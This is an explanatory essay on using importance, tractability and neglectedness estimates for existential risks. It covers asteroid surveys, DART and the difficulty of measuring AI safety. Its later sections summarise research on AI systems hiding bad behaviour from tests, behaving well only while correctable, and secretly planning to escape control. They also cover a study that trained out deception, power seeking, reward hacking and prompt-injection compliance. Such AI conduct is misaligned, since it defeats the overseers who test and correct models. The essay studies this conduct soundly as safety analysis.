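Estimates made with the three-factor framework are usually back-of-the-envelope calculations, or BOTECs. In the EA Forum post *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, Lizka Vaintrob explains why she likes the framework but often distrusts the results. She suspects that many estimates only put numbers on what the people making them already believed. She thinks the framework works best for quick comparisons between narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind that people can picture solving, such as malaria and diabetes. She calls this the "safe zone" and advises readers to trust comparisons less the further they fall outside it. A comparison between malaria and AI alignment falls far outside it, because the problems have little in common, people disagree about what alignment includes, and hardly anyone can picture alignment solved.

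People often name a cause after an approach to a problem. Alignment research, for example, is an approach to the problem that AI systems might kill or permanently disempower humanity. Vaintrob doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could reduce the risk of rogue AI agents making the Earth uninhabitable to about zero, since a developer might, for example, ignore the research. If she is right, the returns level off well short of a full solution. Suppose alignment research could remove at most 30% of the danger, and doubling the field would achieve a tenth of that. Doubling then solves 3% of the whole problem, and a scorer who thinks of a typical hard research question and writes down 10% is more than three times too high. If the research could remove at most 0.1% of the danger, the same guess would be a thousand times too high. Cotton-Barratt's p, the probability that someone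 finds a solution, doesn't correct for this, because researchers might achieve everything they set out to do and still leave most of the danger in place.

Scoring the underlying problem instead of the approach does not remove the difficulty, because any extra money still has to go to some approach. Vaintrob recommends counting only the part of the problem that present-day methods could address, and reducing the importance to match. In the example, the scorer would use 30% of the original importance and a tractability of 10%. This gives the same product as before, but it makes the 30% explicit so that other people can dispute it.

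She uses a trick she calls the "cause-stuffing pump" to show how much a careless boundary can matter. It starts with a cause that consists of vaccinating 100 people, then adds 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone who are extremely hard to reach. The importance of the cause rises about 1,000-fold. Its neglectedness barely changes, because almost nobody was spending money on the people in the war zone. A scorer who accepts Kwa's view that tractability rarely varies more than 100-fold will lower the tractability by a factor of 100 at most. The enlarged cause therefore looks at least ten times better, although the next dollar will pay for the same vaccinations as before.

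The gain disappears if the scorer works out the new tractability instead of assuming it. If doubling the budget would reach ten more of the original 100 people and nobody in the war zone, it would solve 10% of the original problem but only about 0.01% of the enlarged one. Tractability would fall by a factor of 1,000, cancelling the rise in importance. Kwa meant his range for problems that people could solve with enough resources, and most of the enlarged problem couldn't be solved that way.

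People can do this without meaning to. Vaintrob admits having done it herself in documents about "preparing for the intelligence explosion", a possible period of extremely fast progress driven by AI. Counting a good allocation of resources in outer space as part of success in this field seems natural and adds enormously to the field's importance, but nobody has much of a plan for bringing it about. The same mistake is easy to make with existential risk, because the usual definition covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential, and almost anything that might shape the far future fits under that. MacAskill's argument that little-studied areas deserve a fairly high expected tractability is much more plausible for a specific project that nobody has tried than for "making the far future go well".

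Neglectedness should be measured within the same boundary as importance. In Vaintrob's example, someone estimates how valuable it would be if major institutions behaved more sensibly, but then counts only the people who call their work "improving institutional decision-making". This leaves out everyone else who makes institutions more sensible, so the problem looks more neglected than it is. A commenter on the post saw the same mistake in comparisons between the billions invested in AI and the few people working on AI safety. Such counts tend to exclude research on making AI systems robust and reliable, public support, and regulation. If $100 million a year goes to work labelled "AI safety" and another $900 million reduces the same danger under other names, counting only the labelled work overstates neglectedness tenfold. Future spending also matters, because a danger that is decades away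 and attracting attention may have a large field working on it by the time it arrives.

A wide boundary is sometimes right, because some work helps with several dangers at once and achieves more than the same money would if funders split it between them. Vaintrob would score such work as its own cause. She points out that an ordinary bundle of separate problems follows the usual curve of diminishing returns only if each extra dollar goes to the best opportunity in the bundle. If funders spread the money at random, it achieves noticeably less than the bundle's score implies.

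In her reply to the commenter, she sketched an estimate that avoids percentages. Doubling the technical safety work aimed at catastrophic risks might mean adding about 400 full-time people, a number she marked with two question marks. In a year, they might produce as much as the current field does, or half as much if returns are diminishing. The estimate then depends on how valuable the field's last year of work was. That is still hard to judge, but people can examine what the field produced, whereas they can only guess what "5% of AI risk solved" would look like.

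### When part of a solution is worth nothing

Even with a fixed boundary, a percentage is only useful if solving 10% of the problem does some good. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (Fin Moorhouse, 2024) starts from cases where this fails, unlike giving cash to people in extreme poverty, where the next 1% of progress helps about as much as the last. A half-built railway is useless, but the builders know to within a factor of two or three what the rest will cost. Completing 99 steps of a 100-step proof of Fermat's last theorem would have been worth far less than completing all of them, and nobody in Fermat's time could have said whether the proof needed six more months or, as it turned out, more than three centuries. People often describe alignment as an all-or-nothing problem of this last kind.

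For a problem where only a complete solution has value, "percent solved" could mean the share of the work done or the share of the value achieved. If it means the work, people make steady progress, but each percentage point has no value until the final one. If it means the value, tractability is zero until the final step. Either way, an extra dollar is worth nothing at almost every point and an enormous amount at one point that nobody can locate. Scorers therefore use the chance of a complete solution instead, as Cotton-Barratt and 80,000 Hours do. Moorhouse considers this legitimate but warns that the result no longer has much to do with the ordinary meaning of tractability. It measures how much extra effort changes the odds of a solution, which may be very little for an easy problem that somebody will solve anyway.

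His own model uses Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform assumption, with the required effort somewhere between x and y. Let z₀ be all the effort that other people will make before it is too late, and z₁ the total once someone adds to it. The addition raises the chance of success by

ln(z₁/z₀) / ln(y/x)

Suppose a new group increases the total effort by 10%. This adds about 2.1 percentage points to the chance of success if the difficulty is uncertain over two orders of magnitude, but about 0.7 points if it is uncertain over six. All else equal, people who know less about the difficulty should expect their work to make less difference.

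Someone who replaces the range with a single best guess can get a very different answer. Suppose the world is on course to put in 100 units of effort, and the best guess is that a solution needs 105. A 10% push then looks certain to succeed, and its backers may feel that the entire value of a solution depends on them. If the effort needed is uncertain over two factors of ten, the push has about one chance in 48 of making the difference. With six factors of ten, the chance is about one in 145. Moorhouse doubts that anyone makes this mistake so explicitly, but he worries that people working on the big challenges around AI overestimate the chance that they or their community will be decisive.

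In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt agreed with the warning but pointed out that a best guess can also make work look worse than it is. If the guess were 500 units, the same 10% push would look pointless, since 110 units would not be enough. But its chance of making the difference would still be about 2.1% if the range stayed the same. People who expect alignment research to fail would therefore need to be confident that no solution lies just beyond the effort already planned before concluding that more of it is worthless.

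A small chance of success may also be enough. Moorhouse recommends "moderate fatalism", in which people accept that they are unlikely to make the difference but think that the small chance justifies the effort. Suppose a solution is worth $100 billion and the world will otherwise spend $100 million looking for one. Even if the cost of finding it is uncertain over six factors of ten, an extra $10 million has an expected value of about $690 million. The extra spending would more than repay its cost even if the problem had only a 2% chance of being soluble in that range. This defence works well when the solution is worth so much more than the spending, but it relies on having a reason for the range's limits, x and y. People with no idea how hard alignment is could defend quite different limits.

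### Why averages can mislead

Uncertainty causes a further problem when a scorer estimates the three factors separately and multiplies the averages. Moorhouse illustrates it with a puzzle in a box. Someone has prepared one puzzle that pays $1,000 but which you have less than a 0.1% chance of solving in an hour, and another that pays $1 and which you would almost certainly solve. They toss a coin to decide which of the two goes in the box. Before you open it, the average prize is $500.50 and your chance of solving the puzzle is about 50%. Multiplying these suggests that an hour's work is worth about $250. In fact it is worth about $1, half of which comes from the tiny chance at the large prize and half from the near-certain dollar. (The post misprints the first two amounts, making each ten times too large.)

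The averages are misleading because the benefit of success is large when success is unlikely. Alignment could easily have the same structure. Suppose it is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, developers will mostly get it right without help, so the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and doubling the field would remove half of that. If it is hard, the risk is 50%, but doubling the field would remove only 0.5% of it. The average risk is then 25.5% and the average tractability about 25%, which multiply to a risk reduction of 6.4 percentage points. Calculating each case separately gives a reduction of 0.5 points if alignment is easy and 0.25 if it is hard, for an average of under 0.4. Multiplying the averages therefore gives a figure about 17 times too high. These inputs are invented, but many people believe that alignment is hardest in the worlds where it matters most.

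The error can go in the opposite direction if importance and tractability rise together. A scorer can avoid it in either case by listing the possible situations and multiplying the factors within each one. But scoring the factors separately was supposed to make the job easier, and listing every combination removes most of that advantage. Moorhouse suggests also estimating directly how likely some extra effort is to make the difference. He finds it encouraging when people can see a way to attack the problem and explain why others would ignore it.

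### Deadlines

Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that Moorhouse's model leaves out time. In Cotton-Barratt's own model, extra work mainly makes a solution come sooner. Moorhouse replied that by "solving" he meant solving by some date or before some event. This is often the right reading for dangers that arrive with a new technology.

When nobody knows the deadline, though, the expected value of a solution still rises fairly smoothly the sooner it comes. Suppose researchers are certain to solve a problem at the start of 2050, and there is a 3% chance that the danger arrives during 2049. Solving the problem one year sooner is worth 3% of the value of a solution. Solving it two years sooner adds the chance that the danger arrives in 2048. So work that only brings the solution forward can have expected value, even if the difficulty is known exactly and a late solution is worthless.

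A deadline also limits how much work other people will have time to do. In his 2015 report on the timing of work, Cotton-Barratt compared safety research for two scenarios, one in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years and one in which it arrives in the 50 years after that. He assumed logarithmic returns, so the value of an extra researcher depends on the total effort made before the deadline. He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for rough estimates. The median answers were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was less likely.

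That calculation treats future effort as fixed. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work attracts more work, so a field that is 1% larger today will still be 1% larger when the deadline comes. Having more time then no longer reduces the value of work on the later problem, and what matters is how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. On this model, work aimed at later AI was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier problem.

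He built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. His firmest conclusion was that neither kind of work was better by several factors of ten. Individual estimates varied widely, and those for the ratio of total resources ranged from 1.4 to 30. Combining the lowest answers in the first model gives a ratio of about 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150. The results also depend on the 2015 probabilities. If someone now thinks early arrival is as likely as later arrival and keeps the other medians, the models give ratios of 15 and 3, so both favour the early scenario.

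Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid preparing for early deadlines because they dislike looking foolish. If there is a 1% chance that a danger comes soon, the people who prepared for it will seem to have wasted their time 99 times out of 100.

### How long a reduction lasts

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, raises a different question about time. He distinguishes *period risk*, the chance of a catastrophe in one period such as a century, from *cumulative risk*, the chance that it happens at least once over many periods. If the risk in every century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is

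1 − (1 − r)^N

At a constant 20% per century, humanity has only about one chance in 5 billion of surviving 100 centuries.

Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. If the problem is this century's risk, the programme has solved 10% of it. If the problem is the cumulative risk over 100 centuries, it has solved about five trillionths. If doubling a field's resources paid for the programme, it would score 6 points for tractability on the 80,000 Hours rubric under the first reading and, if the scale were extended below zero, about −15 under the second. Both readings are consistent as long as importance is measured over the same period as tractability. The serious mistake is to multiply the 10% for this century by the value of the whole future, which is a case of Vaintrob's mismatched boundary, here between periods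 of time.

Thorstad thinks a famous calculation by Bostrom misleads readers in a similar way. Bostrom imagined a population of one billion living on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ future lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The multiplication is correct for cumulative risk. But for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting those ten million centuries at a constant level of risk, the risk per century would have to be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad prints 1.6). Ord's estimate for the next century is one in six, roughly 100,000 times higher. A tiny reduction in cumulative risk may therefore require an enormous reduction in risk per century, and most of it would have to happen in centuries that people alive today can hardly influence.

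How much, then, is it worth to reduce the risk for one century? Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, answers with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20%, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

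Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. This raises the chance of getting through the century by fr. If humanity does get through, it has this century's value, v, and then faces a future with the same expected value as before, v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The value of the cut is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. There is more risk to remove in the first case, but humanity would probably not last as long afterwards. Removing all of this century's risk is worth v, a hundred years of life for everyone. That is an enormous amount, but far less than the value of a billion-year future.

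Some people would rather count percentage points, since a fall from 20% to 10% may be harder to achieve than one from 2% to 1%. Counting this way makes reducing risk look less valuable when risk is high, because a one-point cut is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. Longer-lasting effects add less value than one might expect. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in this and every future century is worth about 0.56v, compared with 0.1v for cutting it only in this century.

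Thorstad applies the argument to a well-known estimate for pandemics by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion programme that lowers the risk of a biological extinction by 1%, and assumed that humanity would otherwise number ten billion for a million years. At their highest estimate of the danger, 2% per century, the programme saves a year of life for about 12.5 cents. But if humanity faces a total existential risk of 20% per century, it probably won't survive for most of those million years, and the cost rises to about $50. If the programme also lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to about $250. Thorstad uses about $100 per year of life as a benchmark for the best global health charities. The same 1% reduction is therefore either 800 times more cost-effective than the benchmark or 2.5 times less, depending on the level of other existential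 risks and how long the reduction lasts.

He also objects that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the number of lives at stake separately from the risk. A riskier future has fewer expected lives, so multiplying the two averages is the same kind of mistake as in Moorhouse's puzzle.

### The time of perils

These results depend heavily on the risk staying constant. Many people who think existential risk is high also think it is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", when a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. If humanity gets through this period and the risk then falls permanently, reducing the risk now protects a very long future. Bostrom's calculation is also nearly right in that case. If humanity were almost certain to survive every later century after getting through this one, removing a millionth of a percentage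 point of this century's risk would add nearly the same amount to its chance of lasting a billion years.

Thorstad extends the model to cover this case. The risk is r for N dangerous centuries and then drops to a lower level for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f × V(safe)

where V(safe) is the expected value of the future once the danger has passed. The first part is never more than v, so nearly all of any very large value comes from the second. The table gives *High risk, low reward*'s results for a 10% cut in this century's risk when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century. They are in multiples of v, and with constant risk the same cut would be worth 0.1.

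| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The time of perils makes a large difference only if it is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend but will probably live a long life if they survive. They should do a great deal to improve their chances. If the same daily risk lasted for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might do better to enjoy the time they had.

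Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown that the danger will pass so quickly. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but he thinks they don't explain how this would lower the risk by the huge factor required. He takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In it, richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad's main objection is that Aschenbrenner makes consumption the source of risk, whereas most people who worry about AI and engineered pathogens think the danger comes from new technology. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, but governments have little incentive to pay for protection that mostly benefits other countries and later generations.

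The biggest gap is AI, which Thorstad sets aside in a footnote. Advanced AI could conceivably end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every other risk. In the comments on Riley Harris's summary of the paper, one reader called this possibility the main reason people believe in the time of perils and found the omission very unsatisfactory. Another defended the omission because a single paper can't settle everything, and thought the idea of an AI that permanently fixes the world's problems was severely unproven, but later decided it deserved more than a footnote.

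Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, objects to treating the risk as constant. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% per year. This gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which Rendall finds plausible, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which he finds much too low. The true rate is uncertain, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought 0.1% was at least ten times too high. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.1% and 0.01% should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%. This makes a long future much more likely, but it doesn't by itself make a one-century reduction more valuable, because cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v at either rate if the rate never changes.

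A permanent fall in risk has a much larger effect, and it matters even if it is unlikely. Rendall thinks it reasonable to give a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. If the most favourable case in the table, two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, has a 5% chance of being true, that case alone makes a 10% cut in this century's risk worth about eight centuries, 80 times its value under constant risk. Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils would have to be very strong to cancel this. But the result is proportional to the 5%, which is a personal judgement, as Rendall acknowledged when a commenter asked why he hadn't chosen 0.5% or 50%.

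*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) argues that Thorstad's corrections lower the expected value by only a few factors of ten, which is far too little to matter when some estimates put the number of possible future people at 10⁵². If this reasoning is right, tractability can hardly affect the comparison between existential risk work and bed nets, because almost any chance of success multiplied by such a number gives a higher expected value than bed nets. Tractability would still matter for choosing between projects that protect the same future, because the size of that future cancels out.

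The choice of period affects some risks much more than others. Rendall follows Cotton-Barratt in separating dangers that recur for as long as people are exposed to them, such as asteroids and nuclear war, from dangers that come with a transition, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI. The tractability score of an arms treaty should therefore account for the resources needed to keep it in force. If alignment researchers got humanity safely through the transition to superintelligent AI, they might never have to do it again, so reducing that danger by some percentage is closer to solving that percentage of the problem permanently. Rendall adds that some risk might remain even then, unless a benign AI system gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors.

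## Measuring whether the work makes progress

People who fund bed nets can measure what happens to malaria cases and revise their next decision. A tractability score that starts as a guess is still useful if these measurements correct it. Funders of existential risk work can't measure results this way, because the outcome that matters is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. In the earlier example of a programme meant to halve an annual risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, it would take about 2,300 years without the catastrophe for the evidence to favour, by ten to one, the view that the programme worked. If it hadn't worked, there would be a 99% chance that the catastrophe had happened by then.

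Nobody can wait that long, so people use *proxy measures*, which stand in for a result nobody can observe directly. A proxy is useful for scoring tractability only if extra spending improves it and the danger falls when it improves. Researchers can usually check whether spending improves a proxy, but they understand its link to the danger much better for some risks than for others.

### Counting asteroids

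Large asteroids are the existential risk with the clearest feedback. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025) lists 873 known near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across and estimates that about 50 others exist, so astronomers have found roughly 95% of them. For asteroids more than 140 metres across, they have found 11,343, or about 45%, and about 14,000 remain undiscovered. The European Space Agency's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered* says that a kilometre-sized object would have global effects, while one between about 100 and 300 metres across would cause serious regional damage. It estimates that astronomers have found about 30% of the objects in that smaller range.

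The number of undiscovered asteroids is an estimate based on observation. Astronomers count the objects in one part of the sky and extrapolate to the rest, and better instruments can correct the result. NASA's WISE telescope measured heat instead of reflected light, so it could detect dark asteroids that earlier surveys tended to miss. According to NASA JPL's *NASA space telescope finds fewer asteroids near Earth*, the WISE data slightly lowered the estimated number of kilometre-sized objects and showed that astronomers had already found 93% of them. That met the first survey goal NASA had agreed with Congress.

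In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres by 2020. The NASA Office of Inspector General's audit *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that the share found rose from 24% in September 2014 to 45% in April 2025, or about two percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 90% in the late 2040s. NASA's budget for finding and tracking these objects was $41 million in 2025. After NASA missed the deadline, Congress directed it to give priority to NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, and to report every year until it reaches the goal.

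NEO Surveyor should cost $1.6 billion, up from an earlier estimate of $1 billion, and launch by June 2028. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* shows that the mission received $300 million in the 2026 budget. NASA aims to reach 90% within 12 years of operation, or by about 2040, perhaps eight years sooner than at the old rate. The gain could be smaller, because the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a new ground-based telescope, will speed up discovery anyway, or larger, because the old surveys would probably have slowed down as they ran out of easy objects. The eight-year figure is still a tractability estimate based on a measured trend, and the annual counts will show how accurate it was.

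Cataloguing an asteroid lets astronomers calculate its orbit and, in nearly every case, rule out a dangerous impact over the next century. If the 50 or so undiscovered kilometre-sized asteroids are no more likely to hit Earth than the known ones seemed before they were tracked, the surveys have reduced the expected danger from objects of that size by about 95%, without deflecting any of them. If one of the 50 is on a collision course, finding it would give people time to respond.

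Orbital mechanics links the proxy to the danger, and astronomers can regularly test their predictions. In January 2025 the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 passed 1%, the level at which NASA has to alert the rest of the government. By the end of February, further observations had reduced the estimate to a negligible level, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General.

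The feedback is less useful for deciding where to spend additional money on existential risk. Most of the objects that NEO Surveyor will find could destroy a city or a region but not humanity. The search for objects that could threaten everyone is nearly complete, so extra money can do little more to reduce that risk.

### What DART measured

Warning of an asteroid impact is more useful if someone can deflect the asteroid. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres across that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Astronomers used telescopes on Earth to time this orbit before and after the impact. If the spacecraft had only passed its own momentum to the asteroid, the orbit would have become about 7 minutes shorter. Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, reported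 that it had become 33 minutes shorter, give or take one minute.

The extra push came from debris flying off the surface, which drove the asteroid in the opposite direction, much as exhaust drives a rocket. *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (Cheng et al., 2023) expresses this effect as a factor β, roughly the momentum the asteroid gained divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought. A β of 1 means the debris added nothing, and a β above 2 means it contributed more than the spacecraft did.

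*The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) puts β between 2.2 and 4.9. The range is wide because the calculation depends on the asteroid's mass, and nobody knew how dense Dimorphos was. A planner who assumed a β of 4.9 for an asteroid whose true value was 2.2 would deliver less than half the push required.

The European Space Agency sent a second spacecraft, Hera, to reduce this uncertainty. It reached the asteroids in November 2026, and Space.com's *Europe unveils 1st close-up views of asteroid Dimorphos after NASA's DART impact* lists determining the mass of Dimorphos among its goals. Scientists had disagreed about whether DART had left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or done neither, and Hera's first images settled the question. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that DART flattened one face of Dimorphos into a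 crater as wide as the asteroid itself and left the asteroid tumbling.

DART was a single test on a small asteroid. An asteroid a kilometre across with the same density would have about 290 times the mass, so the same collision would change its speed by roughly 1/290 as much if β were the same. There is also no spacecraft on standby for an emergency. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that space officials saw no current way to deflect the asteroids that astronomers haven't yet tracked. Engineers can still say what they would need to build, and they have a measured result to start from.

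### Why AI safety is hard to measure

In AI alignment, people can't observe the outcome and don't know how closely any proxy follows it. Karnofsky's December 2022 essay, *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, gives four reasons for the difficulty, each with an analogy. One is that an AI system may behave well in tests because it has learned to hide bad behaviour, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong passed drug tests while doping. Another is that it may behave well only while people can correct it, like the daughters in *King Lear* who flatter their father until he gives them his kingdom.

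Karnofsky's other two reasons concern systems that don't exist yet. The systems available for study may lack the abilities that would make later ones dangerous, so experimenting on them could be like testing human medicines only on mice. He also compared preparing for systems far more capable than people to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials, since nobody has relevant experience.

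The Armstrong problem affects the measurement itself. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a safe system always passes a certain test. A pass raises the probability that the system is safe from 50% to 91% if a dangerous system would pass only 10% of the time, but only to 51% if a dangerous system would pass 95% of the time. The tester sees the same result in both cases and may have no way of knowing which one applies. Asteroid tracking doesn't have this problem, because asteroids don't change course in response to being observed.

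The *King Lear* problem would remain even if tests showed exactly how a system behaves now. Every test takes place while people are still in control, so more testing under the same conditions would measure that behaviour more precisely without showing how the system will behave once people are no longer in control.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score can also improve when nobody has done anything for safety. Ren and colleagues (2024) examined how far this happens in their paper *Safetywashing*. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark, a standard test meant to measure some aspect of safety, followed that score. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both general capability and the amount of computing used in training. The title refers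 to the risk that developers will present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

If scores on a benchmark correlate highly with capability, safety work can explain little of the variation in them. With a correlation of 0.9, differences in capability would account statistically for about 81% of the variation between models. Suppose a company's old model scored 50% on that benchmark and its new one scores 65%, but the increase in capability alone would predict 63%. Safety research could then have caused only 2 of the 15 points. Someone who credited the whole improvement to the safety team would overestimate the tractability of the team's work more than sevenfold.

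Such benchmarks can still be useful descriptions of a model, since a more capable model may really misunderstand fewer instructions and cause fewer accidents. But tractability concerns what extra resources change, and developers will pursue general capability whether or not anyone donates to alignment research. Ren and colleagues therefore propose limiting "AI safety" research to goals that researchers can separate empirically from general capability.

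Excluding benchmarks that closely follow capability rules out one kind of false progress, but it doesn't establish that the remaining benchmarks matter. A test could be unrelated to both capability and catastrophe. A property could also follow capability closely in today's models but not in later ones, and excluding it would then leave it unmeasured just when measuring it became important.

### Searching under the streetlight

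Measurement also influences what people choose to work on. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth retold the joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thought most alignment researchers were doing the same by choosing problems they could make visible progress on instead of the ones that human survival depends on. He had hoped that the field would settle on shared concepts and methods and then advance much faster, but he now called that hope "basically dead".

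Even a funder acting in good faith will prefer projects that can show progress. Researchers who spend three years on a harder question without results will struggle to find another grant, and many will switch topics or leave. After a few funding rounds, the field will have a good record of solving problems, and anyone who extrapolates from that record will give the field a high tractability score. If nearly all the difficulty is in a part of the problem that the projects avoid, as Cotton-Barratt warned can happen, that score will be far too high, and choosing projects for their visible progress will have made the estimate worse.

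Other researchers thought Wentworth was much too dismissive. Some said people at the best-known research organisations care about the central problem and would notice if their projects couldn't help with it even in principle. Others defended particular kinds of work, such as methods for supervising AI systems through debate and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour that may influence policy even if they add little to theory.

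A more general reply is that scientists in young fields usually make progress by studying something easier than what they ultimately want to understand. Early geneticists learned a great deal about human inheritance from fruit flies, which breed quickly and are cheap to keep. This worked because flies and people inherit genes in much the same way. Alignment researchers who study small models are relying on a similar resemblance between those models and more capable ones, which is reasonable for some failures and doubtful for others. Models of any size may agree with a user's mistaken opinion for the same reason, but a small model that can't plan over long periods is a poor guide to how a more capable one would behave if it were secretly planning to escape control.

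Proxy tasks can also show researchers that they are wasting their time. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defends the use of these tasks. Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is computing. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems closer to practical safety, using proxy tasks to judge its progress. Earlier that year it had tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a network's internal activity into recognisable concepts, on the task of spotting harmful intent in users' requests. A simpler method did better, and the team cut back its research on the tool. This is a case of researchers changing their plans after measuring their results, but it doesn't show that the remaining work addresses the problems Wentworth cares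 about.

According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, thinks that science progresses by developing new concepts that fit together into a new way of seeing a subject, and that the alignment community's biggest mistake was failing to recognise this. If he is right, the most valuable work may produce no measurable improvement for years, and none of the available proxies would let a funder distinguish it from work that will never be useful.

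### Ten known failures

The most complete feedback loop so far in alignment comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They did the work through Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and asked whether AI agents could find ways to train undesirable behaviour out of other models. They chose ten kinds of failure:

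- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's stated belief
- deception, or stating something the model privately knows to be false
- power seeking
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests
- obeying instructions hidden in documents or other data
- making claims that a source doesn't support
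- social bias
- violations of privacy
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, use it on a small model for about half an hour and submit the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results before trying again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

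(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

For example, raising a score from 40% to 85% closes 75% of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Because they compared each model with itself before and after training, they avoided the comparison between more and less capable models that worried Ren and colleagues.

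Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly every kind of failure in simulated conversations with Petri, a tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. This supports using several different proxies for the same failure, since a method can improve one without changing much else.

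The loop was also cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that Claude cost about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the computing used to train and test the small models.

### The comparison with human researchers

The experiment also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. They spent up to eight hours developing an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored. The 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

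The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea once and could not revise it, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure. Taking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If 150 methods were all equally good and random noise had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average.

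In Anthropic's most striking result, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average of six proposals. The agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better than the human participants.

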